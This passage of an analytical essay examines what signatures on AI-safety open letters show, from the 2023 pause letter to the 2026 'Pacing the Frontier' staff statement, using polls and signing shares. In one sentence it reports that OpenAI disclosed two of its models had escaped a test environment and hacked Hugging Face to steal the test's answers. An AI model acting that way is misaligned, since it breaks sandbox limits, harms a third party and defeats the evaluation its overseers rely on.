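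Nineteen signatures is far fewer than the pause letter's total, but unlike that total, it can be expressed as a share of a known group. AAAI has only one president at a time, and the terms listed beside the names run without a gap from 1999 to 2026, so 100% of the presidents from those years signed, including the president-elect. However, the text is so mild that their unanimity is weak evidence of what they thought about a pause. A president could sign it whether they thought a pause was foolish or a good idea that was unlikely to happen.

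BCS, the British professional body for computing, organised another rival letter that July. According to Fortune (2023), its signatories wanted Britain to lead on professional and technical standards for AI jobs, with a code of conduct, international collaboration and strong regulation. The pause letter's signatories had also asked for regulation.

### The defence that it won attention

No company paused, and the letter's supporters have mostly answered that a pause was never the goal. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who signed it, said in AIM's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure* that six months was neither realistic nor sufficient, and that the signatories had proposed it "for concreteness, to get the discussion going". He considered the letter a success because it put the risks on the public agenda. Tegmark told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’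 letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause either. He said people had been anxious but afraid of looking like "Luddite scaremongers", and his main goal was to make them feel safe talking about it.

By that measure the letter did well. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited it with helping to make it normal to express deep fears about AI, and pointed to worried voters, safety commitments the White House obtained from technology companies, and faster work on regulation from Europe to China. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. GPT-4 had come out two weeks before it, and ChatGPT less than four months before that, so politicians would probably have held some of the same meetings anyway. But Mowshowitz later decided he had been wrong to welcome the letter, because opponents spent years using it to mock anyone who warned about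 advanced AI, whether or not that person had wanted a pause.

The attention a letter gets also doesn't prove consensus. A few famous names and a startling demand can get a letter onto the evening news even if most experts reject it, and Elon Musk's signature probably drew more coverage than thousands of unknown ones. Aguirre wrote on the first anniversary that the letter "represented the widespread and rapidly growing concern" about AI. But if the letter also increased that concern, as its defenders say, polls taken in the summer can't show how widespread the concern was in March.

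The attention defence weakens the signatures as evidence, because signing to start a conversation shows only that the person wanted the conversation. A commenter who had seen the letter's preparation from the inside wrote under Mowshowitz's post that one hope was to create common knowledge that many people were afraid of whatever came after GPT-4. That would work only if readers could infer that fear from a signature, and they would have been wrong to infer it from Vardi's or Perilli's.

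In May 2023 Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the pause letter, it makes no policy demand. One of the organisers' stated aims was to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take the most severe risks seriously. The signatories include Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning whom the MIT students had interviewed; Eric Horvitz, one of the 19 AAAI presidents; and Sam Altman and Bill Gates, whose signatures on the pause letter had been fake.

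## Public sign-ups and company staff lists in 2025 and 2026

FLI went back to open sign-up in the autumn of 2025, with a text of one sentence. In the Statement on Superintelligence, which it launched on 22 October, the signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They want the ban to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in" as well. That is a far bigger demand than a six-month pause. (FLI's own pages give two other dates: 22 September 2025 for the statement and 27 March 2026 for the press release announcing it.)

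### The Statement on Superintelligence and its poll

FLI advertised the variety of the first signatories. The press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), names Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton alongside the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, two evangelical leaders, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The Center for AI Safety, in *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. A dozen such names are enough to show that the demand has supporters on both the American left and right, which no signature total could show.

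The signatories don't all read the statement the same way. Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. In the same press release, Max Tegmark said that experts "want to ban it". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and makes "zillions of dollars serving ads", neither of which requires superintelligence.

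The press release mentioned "hundreds" of signatories besides the famous ones, and the newsletter gave a total of over 50,000. By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed 134,015 signatures, more than four times the pause letter's total. FLI screens these signatures with the checks it adopted after the pause letter, so fakes probably don't explain much of the difference. Celebrities with millions of followers might explain it, as might two more years of news about AI.

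FLI released a national US poll the same day. It found that 5% of Americans supported "the current status quo of unregulated development", 73% wanted robust regulation, and 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. The press release doesn't include the sample size or question wording, which it leaves to the full results.

Tegmark summed up the poll as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This repeats a mistake Etzioni made in 2016, when he asked one question and reported the result as the answer to another. The 95% includes people who want mild rules and fast progress, because they don't support unregulated development. The figure that matches the statement is 64%, which is still a clear majority.

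The poll can estimate what share of American adults agree with FLI, which the signature count can't do. The United States has roughly 260 million adults, so 64% would be about 166 million people. Even if all 134,015 signatories were American, fewer than one in a thousand of the people who agree with FLI would have signed. If the poll had found 6% support instead, that would still be more than 15 million people, easily enough to supply the same number of signatures. The signature count is therefore almost no help in determining which level of support is correct.

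Many poll respondents had probably never thought about superintelligence before being asked, and agreeing with a cautious-sounding option takes almost no effort. Someone who finds the sign-up form, types in a name and confirms an email address cares at least a little. But the signatories made public buy-in a condition for lifting the ban, and only a poll can measure that.

### Pacing the Frontier

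On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, published a statement that outsiders could not sign. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of capabilities outpacing people's ability to understand or control the systems. No company or country wants to slow down alone, so the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

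*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) pointed out on the day of release that the signatories don't ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them. He told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". But they were nervous. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test's answers.

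The staff list started with 1,134 names. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reported 1,293 two days later, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 1,324 on 2 August, so about 86% of those names were there on the first day. FLI's list grew more than a hundredfold after launch because almost anyone in the world could join it, while the staff list drew on a few tens of thousands of people, many of whom had presumably seen the text before it went public.

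The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a plain-text copy of the list, headed *Pacing the Frontier*, on the first day. It has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories, so nearly a quarter withheld their names. "Employee" is a broad category here. Most signatories who give a job title are researchers or engineers, but there is also a recruiter, an account executive, a content producer and a consultant, and a handful work at Microsoft, Amazon or small start-ups.

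A false name is harder to keep on this list than on FLI's, because hundreds of colleagues can check an entry such as "research engineer, Google". The organisers also handled some entries by hand. When an OpenAI employee known online as roon signed with a real name, the organisers replaced it with the pseudonym. Readers have to trust that the organisers know who is behind the 267 anonymous entries.

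### What share of the staff signed

Because the eligible group is limited, it is possible to estimate the percentage who signed, which can't be done for an open sign-up. The AI researcher Andrew Trask did so that evening. He counted signatories by searching the statement's web page for each company's name, and took staff numbers from LinkedIn. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The last two columns apply the same staff numbers to the counts in akrolsmir's copy.

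| Company | Signatories (Trask) | Staff on LinkedIn | Share | Signatories (akrolsmir) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 533 | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 330 | 3.2% |
| Google / DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 191 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% | 1,054 | 4.0% |

A text search is a crude way to count people because it would count someone twice if the company's name appears twice in their entry or if they also left a comment. Double counting hardly matters here because the two sets of counts are close.

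The staff numbers are a bigger problem. LinkedIn counts anyone who names a company as their employer, which can include contractors and people who left last month, and it misses anyone without a profile. If it overstated Anthropic's staff by a quarter, the true share would be about 12%. The Google row is worse because its staff count and signatures cover different groups. Google employs well over 100,000 people, so 10,219 must be roughly the staff of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, but the signatories include people from elsewhere in Google, among them a security officer at Google Cloud. Dividing by the whole company's staff would give less than 0.2%, and counting only DeepMind signatories would give less than 1.9%, but neither is the figure Trask wanted.

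People cite the statement because the signatories build these systems, but the percentage's denominator also includes sales staff, lawyers and recruiters. As a hypothetical example, if half of Anthropic's listed employees do technical work and they supplied 90% of its signatures, about 18% of the technical staff would have signed, nearly double the share of all listed employees.

The share is higher still among the most senior people. Five of Anthropic's founders signed, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer also signed, as did Meta's chief scientist. Mowshowitz noted that "a lot more than 4% of the biggest names signed" and thought the organisers had concentrated on senior staff. If he is right, senior employees signed at a higher rate than junior ones partly because they were more likely to be asked.

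As with the pause letter, people who didn't sign aren't necessarily opponents, so the shares are best read as a minimum. At least about a tenth of Anthropic's staff were willing to back the request. A missing name means more when nearly everyone signs, as in November 2023, when about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the board bring back Sam Altman. In 2026, only a small share of OpenAI's staff signed.

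A 4% signing rate doesn't establish a consensus among the staff as a whole, though there may well be one among the chief scientists. Some of the commentary therefore looks careless. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Nolan that "such strong consensus" among bitter rivals was a warning. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who signed, welcomed a "consensus across labs".

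### Signing what the boss signed

A thousand signatures are strong evidence if the signers decided independently. At Anthropic, the chief executive's name was near the top of the list, and the company publicly supported the petition. OpenAI endorsed it too. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the language. The text also resembles Anthropic's published argument from June that the world lacked the tools to deliberately pace AI development.

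Employees who sign a text that their company helped to write, or that their chief executive has signed, take little risk and may even please their managers. In an ordinary staff petition, people sign against their employer's wishes, and the risk they take makes their names worth reading. The lower risk could explain why Anthropic's share is three times OpenAI's.

There is another explanation for that gap. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and the company has attracted people who share their concern, so its staff might have signed at a high rate under any chief executive. The timing also counts against a simple story of pressure from above. Notebookcheck reports that the two companies gave their official backing after the statement went live, by which time most of the first 1,134 had presumably signed. And 267 people kept their names off a statement that was about to get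 the approval of the two largest employers on the list, so some employees evidently saw a cost in signing. (They may have feared strangers on the internet more than their managers.)

Each company has its own interest in the request, since an international scheme that binds everybody would keep it from having to slow down while its rivals carry on. Mowshowitz mentions critics who dismiss the whole effort as profit-seeking, which seems too quick, because a scheme that could really slow the frontier would cost these companies a great deal. But these interests do mean that the endorsements and the signatures are not independent evidence, and anyone who cites "1,300 employees, plus OpenAI and Anthropic" is partly counting the same opinion twice.

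### Softer words, more names

Mowshowitz, who had declined to sign the pause letter, thought this one was superbly drafted. He noted that the signatories ask for preparation but leave open whether anyone should act yet, say "pace" where earlier campaigners said "pause" or "stop", and don't spell out that AI might kill everyone. People who disagree on all three points can therefore sign, and he argued that the drafters could not have said more without losing signatories.

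Nate Soares, who had signed the pause letter, reviewed the new statement clause by clause and called it "softpedaling". The statement opens by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future but this is not guaranteed. Soares called that "one way of phrasing" a dispute among experts over whether AI has a 2–20% or an over 90% chance of destroying civilisation. He wrote that engineers who disagreed in this way about a bridge's safety would close it, and would not begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring.

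Soares objected most sharply to the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspected it was meant to make readers think of models hacking other companies, while letting signatories privately mean machines that replace humanity. He proposed saying that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz agreed that this wording was better and that the existing phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose". He still defended the existing phrase, because using the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures.

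He may be right, but nobody tested it. The organisers could have shown the two versions to different groups of employees and compared how many signed. Some signatories would clearly have supported a stronger statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote on the statement's page that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", and Gao's colleague Micah Carroll wanted the world to be able to choose an indefinite ban.

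Some signatories had reservations and might have dropped out. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thinks a plan would be better than a panicked reaction to a crisis.

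Giving up some clarity to gain a few hundred signatures helps a campaigner, but it can make it harder to learn what AI developers believe. If 300 employees had signed Soares's sentence, we would know that at least 300 of them see a need to be able to stop. The 1,324 who signed the milder text might include more than 300 such people or fewer. Mowshowitz took the statement to show "unmistakably" that many employees are "terrified". Gao and Carroll may be, but a person could sign this text while feeling only that it is sensible to have a way to slow or stop AI development.

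Pacing the Frontier is mildly worded and has only two short paragraphs and one request, so a signature on it is much better evidence of support for what the text asks than Vardi's signature on the pause letter.

### Common knowledge between rivals

John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", a reason that doesn't depend on the percentage. He also wanted the companies to begin designing those mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

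Suppose the leaders of two rival companies would each slow down if they were sure the other would. Both may privately want this, but neither acts because neither knows what the other wants, or whether the other knows the wish is mutual. A public list with both companies' chief scientists near the top gives both leaders that knowledge. A few dozen senior names provide most of this benefit. Anonymous signatures add very little, because a rival can't tell whether any of the signers has the power to decide.

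But the rivals may be in a harder position. Axios describes it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do. Knowing that everyone would prefer a joint slowdown isn't enough then, since each company would still gain by breaking the agreement. They would need a way to verify that the others had slowed down and to punish cheating, which is roughly what the signatories ask governments to help build. So the common knowledge Schulman hoped for could start negotiations in either case, but it could be enough to complete them only in the easier one.

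On 4 September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter in which the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to agree immediately on a voluntary way to pace development together. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the staff statement, had already warned that coordinating a slowdown raises antitrust problems.

### Rival counts

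Other politicians cited the number of signatories. A week after the release, Congressman Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey cited "more than 1,300 employees at frontier AI labs" in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), while calling for "clear, mandatory rules of the road". The signatories didn't ask for such rules, though they may want them.

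Four days before the staff statement, Microsoft led a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its signatories argue that relying on a few closed models is not inherently safe, because outsiders can't inspect them. Willison counts 235 signatory companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, and notes that Anthropic was absent and that OpenAI signed later. Because OpenAI also endorsed the staff statement, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described Altman as trying to be on both sides.

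The two totals aren't comparable because one counts people and the other counts organisations. A small start-up counts as much as Amazon, and a company's signature doesn't show what its employees think. The two texts are also compatible, since someone could want open models to stay legal and want governments to be able to slow the most advanced research.

A survey is a better guide than a signature count to what researchers believe about the danger. In autumn 2023 AI Impacts sent a survey to people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, replied. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Margaret Mitchell's worry about who replied is fair, given the low response rate. The answers are also three years old and predate AI agents doing much of the coding at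 the companies that train them.

Even so, the respondents could have given a probability of zero, and some worked on subjects far from safety. The survey gives a rough estimate of how many publishing researchers saw a serious chance of catastrophe in 2023. The staff statement is newer and comes from people who can see unreleased models, but Sawyer and Gao count equally in its total, and neither had to give a probability.
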